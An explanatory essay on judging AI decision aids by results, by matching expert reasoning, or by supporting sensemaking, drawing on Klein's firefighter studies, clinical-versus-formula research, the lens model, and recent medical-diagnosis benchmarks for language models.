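# Judging AI decision aids against how experts decide under time pressure

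## How experts decide under time pressure, and three ways to judge an aid

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, where time is short, information is incomplete and a mistake can kill someone. Researchers ask fire officers, nurses, pilots and military commanders about events they have handled, and sometimes watch them at work. A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, warnings or recommendations for a decision, or makes the decision for them. Naturalistic decision making developed partly in response to decision aids that had failed when people used them.

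The designers of those aids mostly started from the rational choice model, in which the decision maker lists the options, picks and weights the criteria that matter, and rates every option on every criterion. With weights w and ratings r, an option's score is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and the highest score wins. Gary Klein, the research psychologist most closely associated with the field, described the model's failure in a speech to wildland firefighters, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995). He said that government sponsors had spent a lot of money on such models and then found that they did not work in practice, because people at a fire have neither the time nor the information to rate all the options.

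The US Army was one of the sponsors looking for something better. In 1985 its research institute for the behavioural and social sciences started a programme to make decision research more useful to practitioners, and in 1989 it paid for a workshop of more than 30 professionals in Dayton, Ohio. Their models and methods appeared in *Decision Making in Action* (1993), edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues.

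By then Klein already had his central finding, from a study of fire ground commanders, the officers who place crews and equipment at a fire. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) had defined a decision as choosing one option from two or more, and they expected to hear about difficult choices but rarely did. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, by ShadowBox Training, a company that teaches decision skills along Klein's lines, describes how the first interview opened. A fire chief said it would be short because "I don't make decisions," and explained that he just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down.

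Another firefighter also insisted that he never made decisions, so Klein asked about his last fire, a fairly conventional house fire, and why he had taken the hose inside instead of working from the street. He said that, obviously, an attack from outside would have pushed the fire deeper into the building. He had taken account of the structure, the nature of the fire and the distance to the neighbouring buildings, but had never noticed an alternative. The researchers classed more than 80% of the 156 decision points they examined as this kind of recognition.

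Whether these officers made decisions depends on the definition. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021; this is Devorah Klein, not Gary) contrasts a narrow definition, choosing between alternatives, with a broad one that includes all the thinking by which a person forms and refines a belief or a course of action. If deciding means choosing, an aid should help people choose. But if it is mostly a matter of recognizing what kind of situation this is, an aid can help or do damage well before anyone chooses.

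### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues named their account the recognition-primed decision model. It begins when an experienced person recognises a situation as typical. The officers seldom thought of a particular earlier fire, because they had been through so many that the cases had merged into a prototype, a general picture of how such fires look and behave. In the 1993 book, Klein and colleagues list four things that come with the recognition: achievable goals, cues worth watching, an expectation of what will happen next, and a typical action.

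A fire in a four-storey apartment building shows all four. The commander saw no smoke from the front, went to the basement and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He took it for a fire in a vertical shaft that had just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread further, and the cue that mattered was how far up the shaft it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the eaves and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke down the corridor. All four then changed at once. His goal was now to get people out, and the front stairway, which had not mattered before, became the main escape route. He expected that the fire might spread faster than people could be evacuated, so he stopped the attack,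 called a second alarm and began a search. The occupants survived, but the building was destroyed.

In this account, the commander can also use the expectations to check his understanding of the situation. If events violate them, he may have misread it.

The action an expert recognizes as typical may not suit the case. If there is time, the expert runs a mental simulation, imagining how the action would unfold to see whether it would work. If it would, the expert acts. If it nearly would, the expert adapts it, and if it can't be fixed, the expert drops it and considers the next most typical action.

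One officer in the 1988 study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. Two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which straps on from the front. She was lying face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that it would endanger her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He rejected another standard device, a strap that also attaches from the front, for the same reason. He tried to think of a different way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which fastens from behind with one buckle. He ordered it less than a minute after arriving. He had considered four ideas one at a time, without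 comparing them with each other.

The officer was looking for an option that would work rather than the best one. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, called this satisficing. The overpass rescue also shows its drawback. Ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in heavy coats, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. A rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler and safer, but the officer thought of it only afterwards.

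Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes three variants of the model. In a simple match, probably the most common variant, the person recognises the situation and takes the typical action, as the man who took his hose indoors did. In the evaluation variant, the situation is clear but the person has to check the action, as on the overpass.

The diagnosis variant covers situations that are unclear from the start or stop making sense partway through. The person tries to build a story that explains the facts and, if there are several, judges which is the most consistent and plausible. Klein's example from the 1993 book is an Israeli general watching a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. The general was willing to believe it was a lost commercial flight until it seemed to prepare to land and then fled west. He could not imagine an honest pilot doing that,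 concluded that the flight was not legitimate, and decided to force it down. It was in fact a lost passenger flight. Nothing in the diagnosis variant rules out a story that is consistent and plausible but false.

Klein accepts that experts sometimes compare options, and he expects them to do so more when the data are abstract, groups are in dispute, or somebody has to justify the choice to others.

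### How the interviews work

The evidence for the model comes largely from an interview technique called the critical decision method. It is a form of cognitive task analysis, a group of methods for finding out what people notice and think about while they do a job. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of the psychologist J. C. Flanagan's critical incident technique, with extra questions about cues, fine distinctions and what made a situation look typical.

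In the fire study, the interviewers picked an unusual incident and had the officer describe it from beginning to end before they asked any questions. The officers cooperated more readily because the interviewers listened first. The interviewers then went back over the story and put it on a timeline, showing how long each event lasted and what information the officer had at each moment. They also marked decision points, the moments when the officer could have done something else.

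Finding these took some effort because the officers usually could not name any alternative. The interviewers asked what a novice might mistakenly try, and sometimes had to suggest options themselves. At each point they asked what the officer had seen and heard, whether a rule applied, whether the case fitted a standard scenario, and how long the decision took. They looked first for rules and deliberate comparison, and turned to other explanations only when the officer could give neither. An interview lasted about two hours, and coding one incident took three to seven hours.

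The method can produce very specific findings. At a fire in a plastics factory, an officer trained his hoses on the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn whitish, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the seat of the fire. The smoke stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. This account gives a designer a cue, a change to look for and a time limit, which is most of what an alarm needs. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, recommend the method for finding the places in a task where an aid could help and for designing training.

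### The house fire

The best-known case from these interviews is a house fire that nearly killed a crew. Klein (1998) describes in *Sources of power* how a lieutenant led his men into a one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed the fire twice, and each time it roared back at them. They retreated a few steps into the living room. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong. He could not say what, but he ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor they had been standing on collapsed.

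The fire was in the basement, directly under the living room, and he did not know the house had a basement. He credited his escape to a sixth sense. Under questioning, he recalled that the water had no effect when it should have had some. He also recalled that the living room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire could explain, yet quiet, when a fire giving off that much heat ought to be loud. A basement fire explains all three observations. The water was going to the wrong place, the heat was rising from below, and the floor muffled the noise.

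The 1988 report by Klein and colleagues describes what appears to be the same fire, with different details. The officer is a captain and the house has two and a half storeys. He orders his men out but stays behind because he believes one of them is missing, and he jumps from a window as the floor of the next room gives way. The story seems to have become neater over ten years of retelling. Still, both versions include the heat, the quiet, the hidden fire and the water that had no effect, and the case depends on those details.

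In the model's terms, the officer began a diagnosis and broke it off. He had recognised a kitchen fire and so had expectations about water, heat and noise, all of which proved wrong. He had no better explanation but left anyway, so he made the right decision without understanding the situation.

### One aid, three verdicts

Suppose the lieutenant had carried a decision aid, a program with a feed from a thermal camera on his helmet and a link to the city's building records. Its developers fitted it to data from thousands of earlier fires. A minute before he would have acted on his own, it sounds an alarm and displays "leave now". It based this on the age of the house, the temperature of the floor covering and the time since the first emergency call, but it gives no reasons.

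The results standard judges an aid by how well the decisions made by it or with it turn out. The aid looks excellent here because the crew gets out with a minute to spare, but one fire is a weak test. A device that ordered everyone out of every building would have saved this crew too, but it would also have left many houses to burn, some with people inside. A fair trial needs many fires and must count needless retreats as well as collapses. It should also compare crews with and without the aid, because an accurate alarm doesn't help if the lieutenant has learned to ignore it.

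This program fails the reasoning standard, which requires an aid to use the cues, steps or reasons that an expert uses. The lieutenant reacted to a mismatch between the fire he expected and the fire he got. The program has no model of how a kitchen fire normally behaves, has no microphone, and doesn't use the effect of the water on the fire. A program that passed would compare the heat, the sound and the effect of the water with what is normal for a small kitchen fire, and warn him when they differed.

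This standard is hard to apply because somebody first has to establish what the expert's reasoning was. The lieutenant could not explain his until the interviewers pressed him. In another of Klein's cases, Michael Riley, an air-defence officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, was sure within seconds that a radar blip was an Iraqi missile and not an American aircraft. He said he had seen it accelerate, but the recording showed no acceleration. Rob Ellis, of the British Defence Research Agency, worked out a more likely cue. The missile flew lower than the aircraft did, so the radar picked it up later, and the first blip appeared farther off the coast than Riley was used to. An aid designed from Riley's account would have watched for acceleration and missed the missile, while one designed from Ellis's explanation might have caught it. Whether the second aid would have reasoned as Riley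 did depends on whether his reasoning means the cue he responded to or the reason he gave.

An aid meets the sensemaking standard if it helps the expert understand the situation and notice when their view of it is mistaken. Sensemaking means trying to work out what is going on by fitting data to an explanation and revising the explanation when it fails. The alarm helps a little, because it shows the lieutenant that this is not a routine kitchen fire, but it doesn't show him where the fire is. Out on the lawn he still has to decide what to do next, and he could reasonably send a second crew through another door onto the same floor. A display reading "floor hotter than kitchen, possible fire below" would have helped him far more.

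The aid that helps the lieutenant make sense of the fire would not necessarily have got him out sooner. A lieutenant who stops to read a display and think about basements may stand on that floor longer than one who hears an alarm and runs. In that case, the aid that does better on sensemaking does worse on results. If a basement fire were noisy and the room above it heated up slowly, the program that copies the lieutenant's reasoning might detect nothing odd, just as the lieutenant might not. The program would then fully meet the reasoning standard even if the crew fell through the floor.

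### Two meanings of "matching outcomes"

People sometimes say that an aid need not think like an expert so long as it matches the expert's outcomes. This can mean either of two standards. The results standard is whether the aid gets results as good as the expert's. Agreement is how often the aid chooses what a given expert would choose, whether or not that choice is best.

How often an aid agrees with an expert can differ widely from how often it is right. Suppose that an officer and an aid each make the right decision at 90 of 100 fires where the only question is whether to stay or leave. They agree at all 100 only if they make the same ten mistakes, and they agree at just 80 if their mistakes never coincide. An aid that agrees with this officer at 95 fires could be right at 95 or at 85, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on the officer's wrong decisions or the right ones.

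The gap can widen further when there are more than two possible actions, because an expert who takes the first workable option leaves other workable options unused. On the overpass, an aid that proposed the rope would have counted as disagreeing with the commander, who later saw that he should have used the rope.

Agreement with an expert is easier to justify as a measure when nobody can say what the right answer was. Klein notes that naturalistic researchers concentrate on tasks of this kind and treat experts' strategies as the standard. Agreement may be the only available measure for such tasks, but it shows how closely the aid matches one particular expert, and a different expert might have chosen differently.

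## The case for judging aids by results

An aid that agrees closely with an expert repeats the expert's mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics and biases research tradition, which studies the systematic errors of intuitive judgment. Researchers in this tradition see little reason to build those errors into a machine. They would rather count how often an aid is right and ignore how it reasons.

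One such error is anchoring. In one example, one group says whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and a second group answers the same question about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the two figures, and note that large anchoring effects also occur in courtrooms and property deals. A program that learned to predict these people's estimates would score well on agreement because it reproduced the difference.

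Gary Klein wrote that article with Kahneman in 2009. They expected to disagree about most things but mostly agreed. Their agreement makes the article a useful guide to the evidence for formulas, because Klein had every reason to look for flaws in that evidence.

### Clinicians against formulas

The tradition's distrust of experts goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they predicted better in almost every study.

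Meehl blamed this partly on the neglect of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is overall. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward become violent. A clinician alarmed by one patient's history may put that patient's risk at 50%, even though most patients with similar histories never hurt anyone. A formula fitted to the ward's records starts from 5% and adjusts only as far as the records justify.

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Field tests and an interview left him with a strong sense that he knew each candidate and could predict their performance. The training school's figures showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman noticed that he was still just as confident about the next candidate, and he later called this experience the illusion of validity. If confidence can survive such evidence,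 an expert's certainty that an aid is wrong is weak evidence against the aid.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review, a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies and the clinician in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The formula was much more accurate at diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders, and at predicting suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

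The 65 ties weaken the claim that formulas generally predict better than people, since in more than half of the studies the formula did not outperform the clinicians. Clinicians did better in about one study in 17. For someone choosing an aid, a tie is often good enough, because a formula that only matches a clinician may still be faster and cheaper.

Few of these tasks resemble firefighting. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of them involved noisy or very complex situations, where the available cues only loosely predict what happens next. They conclude that people do much worse than formulas under those conditions, but they reject the broader claim that experts are inept. They know of no study in this research in which clinicians missed a strong cue that the formula caught. They also expect machines to do better than people at the other extreme, where a task is so predictable that people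 fail only through lapses of attention, as with automatic transport systems in airports. They regard firefighting and medicine as fairly predictable, so Meehl's results don't imply that a formula would beat a good fire officer.

Meehl's method still applies, however, because it provides a standard of comparison that field studies of experts usually lack. Naturalistic researchers mostly identify experts by reputation. A fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say a fire would have spread less with that captain in charge. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare the professional with the best formula anyone can fit to the same information. A clinician could be better than every junior colleague and still be less accurate than the formula, and a survey of colleagues would not reveal this.

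### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported that formulas built to imitate clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. He had 29 clinicians judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a standard personality questionnaire. An independent source provided the correct category for each patient. Goldberg used multiple regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, then compared each clinician's accuracy with that of the resulting formula on new cases.

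A model built entirely from a clinician's own judgments can outperform that clinician because it is more consistent. People shown the same case twice often reach different conclusions, while the model gives the same answer every time. It applies the clinician's usual policy without the random departures from it.

The lens model makes this precise. It is a statistical description of how a judge's use of cues compares with the way those cues relate to the true outcome. An analyst fits two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and the other to predict the judge's estimate. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the estimates and the outcomes, is then

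accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the first regression. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues when they have the best possible weights.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the predictions of the second regression. It measures how consistently the judge sticks to one set of weights.
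- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome does.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judge's estimate that the regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero when the judge picks up something valid that the regressions miss, such as a cue that isn't on the list or a combination of cues that matters only when they occur together.

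A judge might have good weights (G = 0.9) and middling consistency (Rₛ = 0.7) in a task where Rₑ is also 0.7. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.44. The model of this judge is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

Now suppose C is 0.5 because the judge uses valid cues that the model lacks. The second term adds 0.5 × 0.51, which brings the judge to 0.70, ahead of the model. With the other numbers unchanged, the judge beats the model when C is above about 0.37.

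By the same arithmetic, an aid that imitates the judge is less accurate than one fitted to outcomes. A formula fitted to outcomes has G = 1, so it scores 0.70. Copying the judge's slightly wrong weights lowers the score by 0.07. If the judge's weights were much worse, with G at 0.5, the model of the judge would score only 0.35, because consistency removes random error but not systematic error. An aid that added the judge's estimate to the other cues and weighted them all optimally would score 0.79 when C is 0.5.

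| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, C = 0 | 0.44 |
| Model of the judge | 0.63 |
| Judge, C = 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Formula fitted to outcomes | 0.70 |
| Formula that also uses the judge's estimate, C = 0.5 | 0.79 |

Goldberg's result implies that C was usually too small to make up for the clinicians' inconsistency. In 2008 Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled a large number of lens model studies and found strong support for the general claim that models of judges predict better than the judges themselves. The judges' inconsistency was a crucial part of the explanation.

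But Goldberg's clinicians had only the same 11 scores as the models, so they had little chance to use cues of their own. The lieutenant in the house fire could hear that the fire was too quiet. A program without a microphone would miss this cue, and an expert's use of such information raises C. A physician's overall impression of a patient with suspected sepsis may also contain such cues. Researchers have to measure C for each job, and they can do so only by comparing judgments with outcomes.

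Goldberg's models used the expert's cues with roughly the expert's weights, so they would do fairly well on the reasoning standard. But their advantage over the expert came entirely from how they differed.

### Diagnosis by language model

Goldberg's models combined 11 numbers, but current systems can take a patient's case from the first complaint to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), published to accompany a paper in *Science*, presented results for a system called MAI-DxO. The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

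*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which turned 304 of the journal's cases into simulations. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

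In pilot runs, many people requested tests that the real patient had never had. Answering "not available" revealed that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. The researchers counted a grade of 4 or more as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

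MAI-DxO imitates how doctors work. One language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one who chooses tests and one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Most medical AI models take in all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO's success could be due to its more doctor-like procedure.

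The scores mostly don't support that. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report on the study, gives the results for the underlying models without the panel. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt. The panel added about four points and lowered the estimated cost. It raised the newer GPT-5.5's score from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases it made almost no difference with either model. GPT-5 may have learned something like a doctor's procedure from its training data, so this is not a clean test of whether doctor-like reasoning helps. But the researchers had to count correct diagnoses with and without the panel to learn that explicitly imitating one added very little to emergency diagnosis.

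The physicians in the 2025 version scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that there were only 21 of them, all generalists working without textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 results, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The critics were right that references mattered, but access to them closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI system's 83%. The physicians still worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally hand cases this hard to specialists or a team.

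The simulation also leaves out most of what makes emergencies difficult. Physicians receive findings as text, and only on request, so they can't notice that a patient has turned grey. Patients don't get worse while a test is pending, and only the test's price represents the delay. Every patient in the journal set has a documented disease, so those cases can't show how often the system would raise an alarm over something harmless. As EconoTimes notes, the scores don't measure the quality of treatment or how patients fare.

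Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'. This will test the system with people who are frightened, vague or in pain. But since the system won't change anybody's care, the study can't measure whether patients do better with it.

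A separate comparison suggests that AI has a smaller advantage in emergency diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model worked from medical profiles and patient histories. Its diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

### A person and an AI together

All of these comparisons are between a machine and a person, but most decision aids advise someone who makes the final decision. In the worked example, a formula that included the judge's estimate did better than either the judge or the original formula alone. People who combine an AI's advice with their own opinion seldom do better than both the AI alone and a person alone.

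In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments on such combinations and found no synergy on average. They define synergy as the person and the AI together beating the better of the two alone. This is a demanding test, because a nurse with an AI may do better than the nurse alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 95 people judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, sometimes with advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right 80% of the time. Trained tutors got 70% right by themselves and 73% in the best of the AI conditions. Untrained people recruited online went from 71% to 77%. Both groups would have scored higher by accepting the AI's answer every time. The trained tutors gained less because they more often overrode correct advice.

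The tutors in this experiment were not veterans; their average age was 22. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist provided the right answers, so "accuracy" meant agreement with those three experts. The study shows how people can fail to benefit from good advice, but it is weak evidence about experienced professionals whose decisions have physical consequences.

A later reanalysis suggests that the average result may be too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined all 74 studies in the original meta-analysis and found that most had left out features that would help participants learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. There was tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that gave this feedback. People need to learn the outcomes to tell good explanations from merely persuasive ones, and when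 the AI explained its advice, synergy was positive in studies with feedback and negative in studies without it.

The studies being compared differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. If it is, a nurse who has used the same aid for two years and seen what happened to the patients might do better with it than the average participant in these experiments.

If a trial shows that an AI alone does better than a person using it, anyone who consistently judges aids by results will want the AI to decide. Kahneman and Klein accept that conclusion for personal loans, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers. They report that lending decisions have become fairer, faster and cheaper. They still want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, although they acknowledge that supervisors tend to grow passive.

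### When results are hard to measure

A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid their loans, but in many emergencies the result is noisy or late, and sometimes nobody can say what a good result would have been.

Noise is the easiest of these problems to deal with because a trial can include more fires, though that can be expensive. Kahneman and Klein compare noisy situations to poker, where skill improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee any particular hand. Suppose that crews make the right call at 90% of fires without an aid and at 95% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need more than 400 fires in each group. One fire station can't supply that number, but many stations together might, and some of the fires could be simulated.

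A warning can change the outcome it predicts, which makes an aid's accuracy hard to judge. If an alarm goes off and the fire crew cools the floor so that it holds, the alarm will be logged as false. Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving the aid to randomly chosen crews and comparing injuries and losses between crews with and without it, because that comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether each alarm was justified.

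When results take a long time to arrive, an aid has to be judged by an earlier measure. For example, a hospital that wants to know how patients are doing after a year may have to use their condition after a day. This is reasonable as long as someone eventually checks that the early measure predicts the later one.

If no one can tell good decisions from bad ones, defenders of judging aids by results can reply that no one can show the expert makes good decisions either, and that the expert has had no reliable feedback to learn from. This is a strong reply, but it works less well when people disagree about what they want. For example, records of past fires can't settle how much damage to a house would justify another minute of danger for the crew. An aid for decisions with no agreed right answer needs some other test.

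Klein's colleagues have a more practical objection, which Kahneman accepts. An algorithm is worth using only under five conditions, and the imaginary program on the lieutenant's helmet would struggle with several of them:

- People must have confidence that the list of variables is adequate. The program ignores sound and the effect of the water, two of the cues that alerted the lieutenant.
- There must be a reliable and measurable outcome. A collapsed floor is easy to record, but the right moment to leave is not.
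- There must be a body of similar cases. The developers had thousands of fires, but floors probably gave way under a crew in very few of them.
- The benefits must justify the cost. A fire service would have to buy the cameras, maintain them and keep the building records up to date.
- Conditions must be unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete. If builders switch to lighter floor joists that burn through sooner, the program's warnings will come too late.

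Kahneman and Klein wrote this list with statistical formulas in mind, and some of its conditions are less strict for general-purpose language models. Nobody had to choose a list of variables for GPT-5 or fit it to the journal's cases before it could attempt a diagnosis. A task can now have a working aid without a measurable outcome or a collection of past cases. But researchers still need both to find out whether the aid is any good, and they have to repeat the test when the work changes.

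## The case for matching how experts reason

The best argument for the reasoning standard is that an aid built on the expert's own cues gives the expert something to check. A trial can show a fire service how often an aid is right, but a lieutenant in a burning house needs to know whether it is right this time. Suppose the program on his helmet gave the right advice at 95% of past fires. When it displays only "leave now", he can't tell whether this is one of the times it is wrong. If it displayed "water on for 60 seconds, heat still rising", he could look at the fire and decide almost at once whether he agreed.

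Experts may also accept such an aid more readily, and they have a better chance of foreseeing its failures. An officer who judges a fire by its smoke knows that wind can make smoke misleading, so on a windy night he or she will be wary of a program that relies on it. The helmet program, however, relies partly on the age of the house and the time since the first emergency call, and nobody on the crew could guess when that combination would produce a wrong answer.

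Experts' cues can also be better than those in textbooks. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviewers took them back through particular cases and drew out a range of cues, including some that no published work on nursing or medicine had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula fitted to hospital records would have missed any cue that nobody had written down, and an aid based on adult patients would have misinterpreted some of the others.

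### Cues, steps and reasons

An aid can match an expert's cues, steps or stated reasons without matching the other two. In the house fire, the lieutenant's cues were the heat, the quiet and the water that had no effect. His steps were to recognise a kitchen fire, form expectations about it, and abandon that view when they failed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense until the interviewers pressed him. A program could base its advice on the age of the house and then display a fluent paragraph about basement fires. That paragraph would match an explanation that the lieutenant worked out only afterwards.

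An analyst can compare how an expert and an aid weight cues by fitting one regression to the expert's judgments and another to the aid's output on the same cases, much as Goldberg did with his clinicians. Comparing only the two sets of predictions can mislead. Suppose heat and smoke have a correlation of 0.9 across fires. An officer who judges strictly by smoke and a program that judges strictly by heat will produce estimates that correlate at 0.9, although they share no cue. Their estimates will differ at a fire that burns hot with little smoke. Separating the weights of cues that overlap this much is difficult with regression, so researchers do better to construct test cases in which heat and smoke point in different directions.

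Steps in reasoning are harder to observe, but a programmer can build them in. In *Enhanced Decision Modeling Using Multiagent System Simulation*, John Sokolowski (2003) turned the recognition-primed decision model into a program called RPDAgent, which simulated a senior military commander. The program stored experiences, each with its cues, goals and typical actions. In a new situation, it searched for a stored experience that fitted, then checked whether the typical action would meet the commander's goals. Sokolowski gave the program and a group of military officers the same amphibious landing scenario, and the program's decisions closely resembled the officers'.

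This tested only whether the choices agreed. A program that rated every option on every criterion might have picked the same landing beach, and the comparison would not have distinguished the two programs. To test the steps themselves, a researcher would need situations in which those steps produce a different choice from other methods. One example is when the first workable option is clearly not the best, since a program that really follows the model should stop at that first option.

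### Scoring against a panel

Another way to measure expert thinking is to ask more detailed questions and compare the answers with an expert panel's. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the method now called ShadowBox to train firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Trainees work through a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, which may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for, and write down their reasons. Then they see how the panel ranked the same options, and why. A developer could put a decision aid through the same exercise.

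Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested this training on US Marines with four scenarios about dealing with civilians, including one in which Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. The score was the share of decision points at which a Marine's first choice matched the expert panel's. Marines who saw the panel's answers improved from 46% on their first scenario to 59% on their fourth, while a group that never saw them finished at 44%. Thirty army officers who used a tablet version, which took about 47 minutes, improved from 48% to 58%.

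The written reasons didn't count towards the score because the researchers had no easy way to turn them into numbers. They assumed that a Marine who chose the panel's option agreed with the panel. So the score measures agreement too, although the questions cover what to watch and find out as well as what to do.

The choice of panel also matters. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and dropped the five whose answers didn't fit the approach the researchers wanted to teach, which was to try to win civilians' trust. Those five had plenty of combat experience but had rarely cooperated with civilians, so leaving them out was sensible. But it means the researchers had decided what good reasoning looked like before they measured anybody against the experts.

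Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, assess a single step of reasoning, which is deciding how a new fact should change a judgment. A question might describe a breathless patient whose doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, then add that the patient has just come off a long flight. Test-takers rate how this affects the suspicion, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

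Experts often disagree about such questions, and the usual scoring rule allows for this. An answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose six of ten panel members say +1, three say +2 and one says 0. An answer of +1 earns full marks, +2 earns 3/6, or 0.5, and 0 earns 1/6, or about 0.17. A panel member picked at random would score, on average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, so even experts would average well below 100% on questions like this one.

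### How language models score

In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a script concordance benchmark for language models in the journal *NEJM AI*. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections in several specialties and countries. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. The published version covered ten models, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores of five:

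| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. They were overconfident, choosing the ends of the scale too often, and they frequently changed their answers when the new fact should have made no difference. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores give that idea only mixed support, since o3 had this training and came first.

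These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. The scoring rule also exaggerates some faults. In the example above, a model that answered +2 would lose half the marks even though its answer was in the right direction. A developer could probably raise a model's score by discouraging extreme answers, without improving its medical knowledge.

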